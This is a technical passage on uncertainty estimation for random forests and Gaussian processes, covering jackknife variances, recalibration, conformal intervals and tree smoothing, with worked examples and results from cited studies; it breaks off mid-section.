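Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, show how to estimate the sampling variance from the trees an analyst already has. One of their two methods, the jackknife, asks how the prediction would change without a particular training case. About 36% of the trees never saw that case, so their average answers the question without any refitting. Let $d_i(x)$ be the difference between the average prediction of the trees whose samples lack case $i$ and the average of all trees. The estimate is then

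$$\hat V_J(x) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i(x)^2$$

The other method, the infinitesimal jackknife, reduces the weight of each case very slightly instead of removing it. It uses the covariance, across trees, between the tree's prediction and the number of times $N_i$ that case $i$ appears in its sample:

$$\hat V_{IJ}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\left(N_i,\, t(x)\right)^2$$

At input 1 in the two-point dataset, a tree predicts 0 if its sample omits the case with target 1, and 1 if the sample includes that case once or twice. The covariance between a case's count in the sample and the tree's prediction is 1/4 for this case and −1/4 for the other, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives a variance of 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.125. The ordinary jackknife gives 0.31, and the inter-tree variance is 0.19. Two cases are too few for a serious estimate, but the ordinary jackknife typically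 gives the higher value of the two jackknives. According to Wager and colleagues, it tends to be too high and the infinitesimal jackknife can be too low by a similar amount, so they suggest averaging the two on small datasets.

With infinitely many trees, the infinitesimal jackknife cannot exceed the inter-tree variance, because it equals the part of that variance that a linear function of the counts $N_i$ can explain. The rest comes from the random choice of inputs at the cuts and from nonlinear effects of the sample on each tree's prediction. Averaging the trees removes most of this remainder from the forest's prediction.

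With too few trees, simulation error inflates both estimates. The excess is about $n/B$ times the inter-tree variance for the infinitesimal jackknife, and about 1.7 times as much for the ordinary jackknife. For the last forest in the table, with fifty cases and 500 trees, the excess in the infinitesimal jackknife is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09, almost as large as the sampling variance of 0.10 that the analyst wants to know. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract the expected excess, which makes the number of trees needed grow in proportion to $n$ rather than to $n^{1.5}$.

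Wager and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of car fuel consumption, with 314 cars for training and 78 for testing. Most of the error bars, which extended one standard error in each direction, did not reach the observed values. They were not necessarily wrong, because they describe how much the forest's predictions would change with new training data and leave out the noise in an individual car's consumption. The standard errors were generally larger for the cars the forest predicted badly. One exception was the 1982 Dodge Rampage, a cross between a car and a pickup truck. The forest predicted its 32 miles per gallon almost exactly, but with a standard error of 2. Wager and colleagues suggest that the forest did not consistently group it with either cars or trucks.

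A prediction interval for a new observation needs an estimate of the noise as well. O'Connell estimates the noise and the covariance $C(x)$ together, in four steps:

1. Estimate the mean and the noise variance at each training input, using forests that did not see the case in question.
2. Draw artificial targets from normal distributions with these means and variances, and repeat this 150 times.
3. Grow two forests with different random seeds on each artificial dataset.
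4. Compute the covariance between the two forests' predictions across the 150 datasets. The simulation errors of the two forests are independent, so they cancel on average.

This requires fitting 300 extra forests, which is feasible with a few hundred cases. In simulations, the resulting 95% intervals covered 94.2% of new observations with 400 cases and ten inputs, and 94.5% with 200 cases and thirty inputs. Intervals that used the infinitesimal jackknife and the same noise estimate covered about 90% in both settings.

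O'Connell attributes the gap to the jackknife leaving out the covariance between trees. This conflicts with O'Connell's own proof that the covariance is the variance of an infinitely large forest over new targets, which is part of what the jackknife estimates. A likelier explanation is that the two methods err in opposite directions. The infinitesimal jackknife can be too low, and O'Connell's estimate was too high on average in all 36 settings tested, because the noise estimate also includes some of the squared bias. In a harder test with 200 cases and 200 inputs, it was typically about 60% too high. This error is useful to someone who wants intervals with the right coverage, because the rest of the calculation leaves out bias.

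### When all trees agree

Trees can agree on a wrong prediction. If both targets in the two-point dataset are 1, every tree predicts 1 at every input, so the inter-tree variance is zero. The Gaussian process fitted by maximum likelihood failed in the same way.

Larger datasets can produce this failure locally. Suppose the commuter writes down twenty journey times to the nearest five minutes, and the five earliest departures all show 20 minutes. For any departure at or before the earliest of them, a fully grown tree predicts 20 minutes if its bootstrap sample includes at least one of the five. The chance that all five are missing is $(1 - 5/20)^{20}$, or about 0.3%. A forest of 100 trees therefore has a 73% chance of giving an inter-tree variance of zero. With 500 trees the chance falls to 20%, but only one or two trees are likely to disagree. If those trees predict 25 minutes, the standard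 deviation is about 0.3 minutes, although rounding alone can cause an error of up to 2.5 minutes.

Large leaves also produce agreement, as in the forest without cuts. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, provide evidence from real data on how much this matters. They predicted the weight of vegetation per hectare in a region of Colombia from satellite images, and used the inter-tree variance of random forests with different maximum depths, meaning the number of successive cuts a tree may make. These are their results for forests of 1,000 trees, averaged over five runs:

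| Maximum depth | Standard deviation of standardised errors (ideally 1) | Targets within one stated standard deviation (ideally 68%) | R² (share of variance explained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 6.6% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 16.5% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 29.5% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 40.0% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 75.1% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 74.4% | 0.71 |

Increasing tree depth from 6 to 20 hardly changes accuracy but reduces the typical overconfidence from a factor of six to less than two, so accuracy alone gives an analyst little basis for choosing between these forests.

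The two calibration columns give conflicting results for the deepest forests. At depth 10, more than the expected share of targets fall within one standard deviation, so most of the stated uncertainties are, if anything, too large. Yet the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 3.5. A few extreme cases can explain this, since 1% of cases missing by 35 times their stated uncertainty would be enough to produce a value of 3.5. These are probably inputs where nearly all trees gave similar, wrong predictions. Adding trees makes it less likely that all of them agree by chance. Consistent with this explanation, going from 100 to 1,000 trees at depth 20 reduced the standard deviation of the standardised errors from 2.6 to 1.7, while the share of targets within one standard deviation rose only from 71% to 74%.

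The study's values above 100 are for XGBoost, not random forests. XGBoost grows trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, and its uncertainty came from separate models for the upper and lower quantiles. The study's main comparison gives the random forest a value of 6.96, with 19.1% of targets within one standard deviation. In the comparison of depths, however, the forests with a value near 7 had almost 40% of targets within one standard deviation, so it is unclear which depth the main comparison used.

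The region had about 144,000 measurements, so a tree of depth 6 still has thousands of cases in a typical leaf. With fifty cases, the same depth can be enough to isolate each one. The result therefore applies to small datasets in terms of the number of cases per leaf, not the depth of the tree.

### Adding the variance within leaves

A leaf with several cases contains information about the noise that the inter-tree variance ignores, because each tree reports only the leaf's average. Frank Hutter and colleagues, who wanted to predict how long algorithms take to solve a problem, developed a variant of random forests that uses this information. They describe their models in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012). Their variance comes from the law of total variance, the same rule that gave the variance of a Gaussian process averaged over hyperparameters:

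$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} s_b^2(x)}_{\text{mean leaf variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(t_b(x) - \bar t(x)\right)^2}_{\text{variance of leaf means}}$$

Here $s_b^2(x)$ is the variance of the training targets in the leaf of tree $b$ that contains $x$. In the example of the four mornings, suppose every tree puts a 7:10 departure in a leaf with the 20- and 22-minute journeys. The inter-tree variance is zero, but the leaf variance is 1, so the total variance is 1. For a departure at 7:30, suppose half the trees predict 21 minutes and half predict 35, again with a leaf variance of 1. The inter-tree variance is 49, so the total variance is 1 + 49 = 50.

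For the forest without cuts, the total variance is about 0.98 times the noise variance. The true error variance is 1.02 times the noise variance, so the discrepancy has fallen from a factor of 52 to 4%. But if every leaf holds a single case, all leaf variances are zero and the total variance equals the inter-tree variance. The fully grown forest with one input therefore still gives 0.53 instead of 1.47. The method needs several cases in each leaf, and a floor on the leaf variance in case the targets in a leaf happen to be equal. For example, when journey times are rounded to five minutes, the rounding error has a variance of about 2.1, so the floor should be at least that high.

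Leaf variance includes noise and, where the function is steep, variation in the targets caused by differences in their inputs. This extra variation increases the estimated uncertainty where the trees are most likely to be biased, which usually helps. Beyond the outermost training point, however, both the total variance and the inter-tree variance are constant.

A quantile forest uses the same information without assuming a normal distribution. It keeps all the training targets in the leaves and takes quantiles from their weighted distribution. Young and Keshav tested one with the same settings as the forest in their main comparison. Its standardised errors had a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 6.96 for the main forest, but its R² was lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.72.

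Software packages differ in which variance they use. Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *mlr3mbo* that the optimisation package SMAC3 uses the standard deviation of the predictions from only ten trees, although an earlier version had switched to the total variance. Their own package uses 500 trees and the total variance. If the trees' predictions are normally distributed, the variance estimated from ten trees has a relative standard error of 47%, compared with 6% for 500 trees. At input 1 in the two-point dataset, where a quarter of trees disagree with the rest, ten trees have a 6% chance of all making the same prediction. When Becker and colleagues reduced their own forests to ten trees, the optimiser did notably worse, which they attribute to unstable uncertainty estimates. Less accurate mean predictions may also have contributed.

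### Random cuts and larger samples

The uncertainty estimate from an ordinary forest changes in steps rather than growing gradually with distance from the data. Five training points on a line form ten pairs, so a tree can cut at no more than ten midpoints. Between these positions, the prediction and the variance between trees are constant. Kim and Choi (2022), in *On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization*, trace the problem to the standard method's fixed cut positions and its use of the bootstrap.

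The bootstrap is to blame for uncertainty at the training points themselves. A sample of $M$ draws from $N$ cases contains on average

$$N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^M\right]$$

different cases. With five draws from five cases, this is 3.36, so at any training point about a third of the trees have never seen the target there and predict from its neighbours. With twenty draws, the average rises to 4.94 and only about 1% of the trees lack a given case.

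Kim and Choi call their solution bagging with oversampling. For each tree, the algorithm draws a sample with replacement that is several times as large as the dataset (four times in their experiments). At each cut, it picks some of the inputs at random and, for each, a random position between that input's lowest and highest values in the cell. It then makes the best of these cuts and continues until the cells are small enough. The forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and its uncertainty is the total variance.

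The two-point dataset shows what each change contributes. If a tree has both points in its sample and places its cut at random between them, it predicts 1 at input $x$ with probability $x$. Without any resampling, the inter-tree variance between the points is therefore $x(1-x)$, which is zero at both points and largest halfway between them. These are the standard deviations for several designs, with the Gaussian process from the previous section for comparison:

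| Model | Input 0.5 | Input 1 | Input 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Random cuts, ordinary bootstrap | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Random cuts, no resampling | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Random cuts, fourfold oversampling | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.00 |

Random cuts alone make little difference, because a quarter of the trees still lack the nearest point. Combined with oversampling, they make the uncertainty small at the training points and large in the gap, much as in a Gaussian process. Outside the data, the uncertainty estimate is worse than before. At input 300, nearly every tree predicts the target of the outermost point, so the standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.06.

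Kim and Choi illustrate their method with five noisy observations of a sine curve. They fitted a Gaussian process and six tree-based models, and plotted each prediction with a band of 1.96 standard deviations. The bands of the ordinary forest and several other tree models did not follow the expected pattern of narrowing near the observations and widening in the gaps between them. The band of the oversampled forest did. This is one dataset judged by eye, and a plausible shape is no proof of calibration, but it agrees with the calculation for two points. (They also report good results when using the method for optimisation.)

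A narrow band at a training point is appropriate only if the measurements have little noise. With fully grown trees, fourfold oversampling and pure noise, about 98% of the trees repeat the noisy target at a training input. The inter-tree variance there is about 0.03 times the noise variance, while the error variance of a new measurement is nearly twice the noise variance. The mean squared standardised error would therefore be above 50, about as bad as for the forest without cuts. With larger leaves, the leaf variance would include some of the noise, but the band at the training points would be wider.

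## Correcting the uncertainty estimates

Recalibration corrects a model's uncertainty estimates using the size of its actual errors. Those errors have to come from cases outside the training data, because a flexible model fits its training targets more closely than it will fit new ones.

### One factor for every variance

The simplest correction multiplies every stated variance by the same number $a$. If $m$ is the mean squared standardised error on $N$ held-out cases, their average log loss becomes

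$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln a + \frac{m}{2a}$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $(a - m)/(2a^2)$, which is negative below $a = m$ and positive above it, so the best factor is $m$. If errors are typically twice the stated standard deviation, $m$ is 4 and the correction doubles every standard deviation. The log loss on the held-out cases falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}(m - 1 - \ln m)$, or 0.81 in this example. Allison and colleagues prove that multiplying a Gaussian process's signal and noise variances by $m$ applies exactly this correction.

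The five journeys with standard deviations divided by ten had a mean square of 98 and a log loss of 48.8. Multiplying the variances by 98 brings the loss back to 2.72, but the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error stays at 0.7, because a common factor can't change the order of the uncertainties.

The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) illustrates this with a plot of actual against stated error on logarithmic axes. Changing the factor moves all the points by the same distance and leaves their pattern unchanged. Rasmussen and colleagues' forests gave low uncertainties that were too low and high ones that were too high, and they would still have both faults after any such shift.

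If the recalibration factor is estimated from 20 held-out cases with normal errors, its standard error is about 32%, which adds about 0.03 to the expected log loss on new cases. Recalibrating with 20 cases therefore lowers the expected log loss only if the original standard deviations were more than about 15% too small or 20% too large. These thresholds are higher when the errors are heavy-tailed.

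Heavy tails also make the factor sensitive to single cases. Suppose 19 of the 20 held-out journeys have a mean squared standardised error of 1, and the last is the journey that took 23 minutes when the trees predicted 21 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its squared standardised error is 400, so the factor is (19 + 400)/20, or about 21, and every standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of that, 4.6. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, found that the mean squared standardised error is less sensitive to heavy tails than a comparison of mean squared error with mean variance, but still expects heavy tails to impair recalibration methods based on such statistics.

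A forest with few trees needs a further adjustment. The variance of ten trees' predictions is sometimes far too low by chance, and dividing by it produces some very large standardised errors, so the factor comes out too high. For $M$ trees, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* recommends

$$a = \frac{M-3}{M-1}\,m - \frac{1}{M}$$

which requires at least four trees. With ten trees and $m = 1.5$, this gives 1.07, so a forest that looked clearly overconfident was nearly right. With 500 trees the adjustment is negligible.

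More flexible corrections can change the pattern of the uncertainty estimates as well as their scale. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) examines one that sorts cases into bins and gives each bin its own scaling factor. But with 20 held-out cases in four bins, each bin has only five cases, and each factor has a standard error of 63%. Levi and colleagues preferred a single factor partly because it is less likely to overfit the held-out data. In their tests on neural networks, it did about as well as the much more complex method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which adjusts every quantile separately.

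### The calibrated bootstrap

Holding out 20 of 100 cases also makes the model worse. Palmer and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts, fit the model to four, record its errors and predicted uncertainties on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They do this for four different divisions, so each case contributes four errors, and the final model can still use all the data.

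Their method, the calibrated bootstrap, starts from the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predictions of models fitted to different bootstrap samples. In a random forest these are the trees. It replaces $\sigma$ with

$$\sigma_{\text{cal}} = a\sigma + b$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss of the cross-validation errors. The constant $b$ is useful for forests because it acts as a floor. When all trees agree, $\sigma$ is zero and no factor can change that, but $\sigma_{\text{cal}}$ is $b$. The order of the uncertainties stays the same as long as $a$ is positive.

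The main tests used an artificial dataset with 500 training points and two materials datasets of computed values. One, with 408 cases, lists the energy an impurity atom needs to move through a metal, and the other lists the stability of perovskite oxides. The forests had 500 trees. Palmer and colleagues fitted 200 Gaussian processes to different bootstrap samples and, for comparison, also applied the correction to the posterior standard deviation of a single Gaussian process. In the table, the spread and the slope should both be 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the standardised errors, and the slope is that of a line through a binned plot of actual error against estimated uncertainty.

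| Model and data | $a$ | $b$ | Spread before | Spread after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, artificial | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Forest, impurities | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Forest, perovskites | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 200 Gaussian processes, impurities | 1.87 | 0.05 | 2.18 | 0.96 | 1.78 | 0.91 |
| Posterior of one Gaussian process, impurities | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

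All three forests were underconfident before the correction. This is expected with deep trees and targets with little noise, because averaging cancels much of the trees' disagreement. The biomass forests of Young and Keshav were overconfident, some severely, so a correction factor estimated on one dataset should not be applied to another.

The Gaussian process in the last row looked acceptable on average, with a spread of 0.88, but its stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to its errors. The correction could therefore do little more than replace the posterior standard deviation with a nearly constant value. The 200 bootstrapped models were overconfident by a factor of two, but they disagreed more where their errors were larger, so rescaling corrected their uncertainty estimates. One possible reason is that refitting to different samples lets the targets affect the spread of predictions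 at each input, while the posterior variance depends on the targets only through the hyperparameters. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, and it takes a lot of computation, since 20 cross-validation fits of 200 models each require 4,000 Gaussian processes.

Palmer and colleagues also added noise to the artificial data. With a noise standard deviation of up to 0.2 times that of the targets, the correction worked as well as it had without noise. At 0.5 times, $a$ fell to 0.17 and $b$ rose to 0.41, so the corrected uncertainties were nearly constant. This is approximately correct, because most of the error at that level was noise of the same size everywhere.

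The correction works less well when bias dominates. For ridge regression, a linear model, the slope was still 0.60 after correction, even though the spread was 1.06. The correction also failed on test cases that differed strongly from the training data. Palmer and colleagues warn that the corrected values in such cases are likely to be too low, "perhaps severely", and that the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process may be a better warning sign.

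Folie and Hutchinson (2022), in *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, propose a variant that takes less computation because it needs no extra fits. For each training case, they compute a standardised error from the mean and standard deviation of the predictions of the trees not trained on it. They then find the value below which 68.3% of the absolute standardised errors lie. This value would be 1 if the errors were normal and the standard deviations correct, so they multiply every standard deviation by it.

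A percentile hardly reacts to outliers. In the example of the 20 journeys, the standardised error of 20 counts as one of several large errors, and the percentile would be the same if that error were 2. On an artificial function with 128 training points, maximising the likelihood gave a larger factor than the percentile did, because it had to accommodate a few large errors. The better choice depends on the use. The percentile makes the 68% intervals right but can leave the 95% intervals too narrow, and it gives a worse log loss than maximum likelihood on the errors used for calibration. It also has no counterpart to $b$, so the estimated uncertainty remains zero when all the trees in a forest agree.

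### Citrine's jackknife with an added error term

Citrine Informatics, a company that makes software for developing materials, starts from the jackknife variance rather than from the trees' disagreement. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Citrine Informatics*, give the formula that the company uses for its random forests:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left[\sigma_i^2(x),\, \omega\right] + \tilde\sigma^2(x)$$

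Here $\sigma_i^2(x)$ is the contribution of training case $i$. It combines the ordinary and the infinitesimal jackknife and includes the correction for a limited number of trees. Subtracting this correction can make a contribution negative, so the formula replaces any value below the threshold $\omega$ with $\omega$. The sum is therefore at least $n\omega$, however closely the trees agree.

The jackknife estimates how much the forest's prediction would change with new training data. Ling, Hutchinson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *High-Dimensional Materials and Process Optimization using Data-driven Experimental Design* that it can understate the uncertainty due to noise and unmeasured variables. The term $\tilde\sigma^2(x)$ has to account for the rest. Citrine calls it a bias term, but it would have to account for almost all of the variance in the earlier forest without cuts, which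 was trained on pure noise.

A shallow decision tree predicts this extra term from the inputs. A tree with a few leaves can distinguish a noisy region from a quiet one, but has too few parameters to fit every individual error. With only one leaf and no jackknife part, the formula gives every case the same uncertainty, the root mean squared out-of-bag error. Venetos and colleagues compared the full formula with this constant by cross-validation on four datasets. The full formula's standardised errors were closer to a normal distribution, but still had moderately heavy tails.

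Folie and Hutchinson, who developed their method at Citrine, point out that many studies have used the jackknife on its own as if it gave prediction intervals, and they show two simple functions for which it greatly understates the error. Citrine's added term addresses this problem in principle, but in a dataset of fifty cases, even a shallow tree has perhaps ten or fifteen errors per leaf from which to estimate a variance.

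### Conformal intervals and what they guarantee

All of these corrections end with a standard deviation, and turning it into a 90% interval requires an assumption about the shape of the errors. Conformal prediction needs no such assumption. In its simplest form, the analyst

1. fits a model to one part of the data,
2. computes its absolute errors on $n$ other cases, the calibration set,
3. sorts these errors and picks the one with rank $k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up,
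4. adds this error to every new prediction, and subtracts it, to get the two ends of the interval.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The error on the new case is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks among all the errors. It is therefore no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration error with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, and $k$ was chosen to make this at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and for any distribution of the errors.

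The rank $k$ cannot exceed the number of calibration cases $n$, so a 90% interval requires $0.9(n+1) \le n$, or at least nine cases. With nine, the interval's half-width is the largest of the nine errors, while with eight, only an infinitely wide interval meets the guarantee. A 95% interval requires at least 19 cases, as does a 90% interval that must exclude 5% of the targets at each end.

Nine calibration cases are enough for the 90% guarantee but not for a reliable interval, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. The interval from any particular set of nine has a fixed coverage, which is below 80% for about 13% of such sets ($0.8^9$). With 20 calibration cases, the figure is still about 7%.

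The 90% coverage is also an average over inputs. The commuter's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes for departures before 7:20 and 5.3 minutes afterwards. With half the journeys in each period and plenty of calibration data, the conformal interval is the prediction plus or minus 6.8 minutes. It covers 99.9% of the early journeys and 80% of the later ones, so the guarantee holds on average but is of little use to someone who always leaves at 7:45.

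An analyst can divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before sorting, and multiply the selected value by the predicted standard deviation for the new case. The intervals then vary in width and keep the same guarantee. Whether they are wide in the right places depends entirely on the model's standard deviations. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 4 minutes for every journey, the result is again 6.8 minutes.

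The procedure does not detect unusual cases. A departure at 3:00 in the morning is not exchangeable with departures between 7:00 and 8:00, so the guarantee does not apply to it, but the simple version still gives it an interval of the usual width.

### Recalibrated Gaussian processes

Rescaling a Gaussian process's posterior variance does not change its shape. If the length scale is wrong, the intervals widen too quickly or too slowly with distance from the data, and no scaling factor can correct this. Capone and colleagues therefore use separate hyperparameters for the prediction and for its uncertainty.

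They fit a Gaussian process to the training data in the usual way and keep only its mean. To find the value below which the target should fall with probability $p$, they take the posterior standard deviation of a second Gaussian process with hyperparameters $\theta$, and divide the errors on a calibration set by it. The quantile $\beta$ of these standardised errors at level $p$ gives the predictive quantile

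$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma_\theta(x)$$

For every choice of $\theta$, this puts the right share of calibration targets below the line. The method then picks the $\theta$ with the smallest sum of $\beta^2\sigma_\theta^2$ over the calibration cases, which gives the narrowest predictive distributions. It repeats this for other levels, with constraints that stop the quantiles from crossing.

Under their theorem, the coverage of each quantile, again averaged over inputs, is within $1/(n+1)$ of its target for $n$ calibration cases. Some caution seems advisable when $n$ is small, because the counting argument for conformal intervals requires a rule for scaling the errors that is fixed in advance, and here the calibration cases help to choose that rule. With twenty calibration cases and ten length scales, the intervals would probably fit those cases better than new ones.

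The experiments used seven datasets, with 100 repetitions each. Six of the datasets were split into 60% training, 20% calibration and 20% test data. The largest, with more than 80,000 rows, was split into 8%, 2% and 90%. The table gives the average width of the 95% intervals on five of the smaller datasets. "Rescaled" is the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which multiplies the posterior standard deviation by a different number at each confidence level. "Constant" ignores the posterior variance and puts the same interval around every prediction.

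| Dataset | Uncorrected | Rescaled | Constant | Separate hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Yacht | 11 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| Auto MPG | 11 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| Wine | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Concrete | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.93 |

All three corrections reached about the same calibration error, far below that of the uncorrected model. On Boston housing, for example, the error fell from 0.041 to 0.003. The uncorrected intervals were several times too wide on most of these datasets, so even the crudest correction helped a lot. More surprisingly, the rescaled and constant intervals have almost the same width. If the posterior variance had carried much information about where the errors were large, the rescaled intervals should have been narrower. The variance from Palmer and colleagues' single Gaussian process, with a slope of 0.11, also carried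 little information about the size of the errors.

Separate hyperparameters cut the interval width by roughly half or more and lowered the log loss on all five datasets, for instance from 0.63 to 0.03 on the fuel consumption data. On the two largest datasets in the study, the log loss was higher than with simple rescaling, and on one of them it was far higher (3.6 compared with −1.3). The intervals there were also much narrower, so the loss was probably higher because a few targets fell far outside them. The smallest calibration sets in these experiments had more than fifty cases, and the method has not been tested with ten or twenty.

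### Out-of-bag errors and similar cases

A forest does not need a separate calibration set, because each tree leaves out about a third of the cases. Folie and Hutchinson describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that computes the out-of-bag error of every training case and uses quantiles of these errors to set the interval around each new prediction. With fifty cases, this gives fifty errors without holding out any training data. The guarantee is weaker, however, because Zhang and colleagues prove only that the coverage approaches the stated level as the dataset grows. Folie and Hutchinson also cite later work on related intervals that proves bounds for small samples.

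The intervals have the same width everywhere. On test data similar to the training data, they were about as well calibrated as Folie and Hutchinson's rescaled standard deviations. When the test data came from a very different distribution, the intervals were too narrow, and the rescaled standard deviations were better calibrated.

In *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025) vary the interval width by using only the errors of similar cases. They measure similarity by how often two cases share a leaf in the forest, giving more weight to leaves that contain few other cases. For a new case, the method finds the $k$ closest training cases and adds the quantiles of their out-of-bag errors to the prediction. If the commuter's late journeys are hard to predict, a new late journey gets a wide interval, because its neighbours are mostly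 late journeys with large errors. With $k = n$, the method reduces to constant-width intervals.

On 35 datasets, Rhodes and colleagues found that about 200 neighbours were generally enough for correct coverage. The datasets had 8,200 rows on average, so 200 neighbours were about 2.4% of a dataset of average size. A dataset of 100 cases doesn't have that many neighbours to use. Using 20 would be more local, but the ends of a 90% interval would then depend on the one or two most extreme errors on each side.

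Their headline comparison also deserves some scepticism. They scored each method by

$$\frac{1}{\text{width} \times (1 + |\text{coverage} - \text{target}|)}$$

where higher is better, and the averages were 1.97 for the local intervals, 1.85 for constant ones and 1.76 for quantile forests. This score rewards overconfidence. For normal errors, an 80% interval is 22% narrower than a 90% interval. A method that supplies 80% intervals when asked for 90% pays a penalty of only 10% for the missing coverage, and its score rises by about 17%. The lead of the local intervals over the constant ones is 7%, so the score alone cannot show that they are better.

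### Smoothing the trees

The corrections so far take the forest as it is and adjust what it reports. Liu and colleagues, in the first version of their paper (May 2025), change the predictions as well. They average each tree over small random shifts $\delta$ of the input:

$$\tilde t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[t(x + \delta)\right] = \sum_j c_j\, P(x + \delta \text{ lies in leaf } j)$$

where $c_j$ is the prediction of leaf $j$. Far from any cut, the shifted input almost always stays in the same leaf and the prediction hardly changes. Near a cut, the prediction becomes a weighted average of the leaves on both sides, so the step turns into a slope.

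The same shifts give each tree a variance of its own, which an ordinary tree lacks:

$$v(x) = \sum_j c_j^2\, P(x + \delta \text{ lies in leaf } j) - \tilde t(x)^2$$

In the example of the four mornings, the tree predicts 21 minutes before 7:30 and 35 minutes after it. Suppose the shift follows a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, with a scale of 5 minutes. A departure at 7:29 then has a 41% chance of landing on the other side of the cut, and the smoothed prediction is 26.7 minutes with a standard deviation of 6.9. At 7:10 the chance is 0.9%, and the prediction is 21.1 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.3. The ordinary tree predicts 21 minutes at both times, with no uncertainty.

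This variance comes from the difference between neighbouring leaves, so unlike the leaf variance of Hutter and colleagues, it does not fall to zero when every leaf holds a single case.

#### How uncertain is a cut?

Liu and colleagues justify the random shift with a theorem about the simplest possible tree, a stump, which makes one cut. Suppose the true function is 0 below a point $b$ and 1 above it, there is no noise, and the $n$ training inputs are spread uniformly at random between $b - w$ and $b + w$. The stump places its cut $\hat b$ halfway between the two training points on either side of $b$. Then, as $n$ grows,

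$$n(\hat b - b) \to w L$$

in distribution, where $L$ follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1. For large $n$, the error in the cut is therefore approximately Laplace with scale $w/n$.

There are on average $n/(2w)$ training points per unit of length, so the distance from $b$ to the nearest point on each side is approximately exponential with mean $2w/n$. The cut's error is half the difference between these two distances. The difference between two independent exponential variables with the same scale follows a Laplace distribution with that scale, so the cut's error is approximately Laplace with scale $w/n$.

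Moving the cut changes a prediction in the same way as moving the input by the same amount in the opposite direction. Averaging predictions over shifted inputs therefore imitates averaging them over the cuts that other training samples would have produced.

With $n = 50$ and $w = 1$, the scale is 0.02. At a distance $d$ from the cut, the chance of landing on the wrong side is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d/0.02}$, and since the two leaves predict 0 and 1, the added variance is $p(1-p)$:

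| Distance from the cut | Chance of the wrong side | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The uncertainty is concentrated in a narrow band around the cut. The added standard deviation falls from 0.5 at the cut to 0.06 at a distance of 0.1, which is a twentieth of the input range.

Smoothing adds almost no variance far outside the data. No tree has a cut beyond the outermost training point, so the added variance decays exponentially with distance from the last cut. For the commuter's 3:00 a.m. departure, four and a half hours from the cut, it is effectively zero. The disagreement between trees is still constant there, so a smoothed forest is no better than an ordinary one at flagging an unfamiliar input.

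The Laplace distribution's sharp peak leaves a kink in the smoothed function. Liu and colleagues consider two smooth substitutes, the normal distribution and the hyperbolic secant, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off exponentially like those of the Laplace distribution. The tails affect the added variance. At a distance of 0.1, a normal shift with the same standard deviation as the Laplace shift in the table would add a variance of only 0.0002.

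The algorithm picks the smoothing scale that minimises the out-of-bag squared error, because the theorem does not determine the scale for real data with many inputs, noisy targets and functions without clean steps. Using the errors on the training cases would favour too little smoothing, because an unsmoothed tree reproduces its own targets best. The out-of-bag scale is chosen for accurate predictions, so it need not give the most accurate variance.

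#### Three sources of variance

The predictive variance of the smoothed forest has three parts:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b(x)}_{\text{within trees}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\left[\tilde t_b(x)\right]}_{\text{disagreement between trees}} + \underbrace{\hat\tau^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

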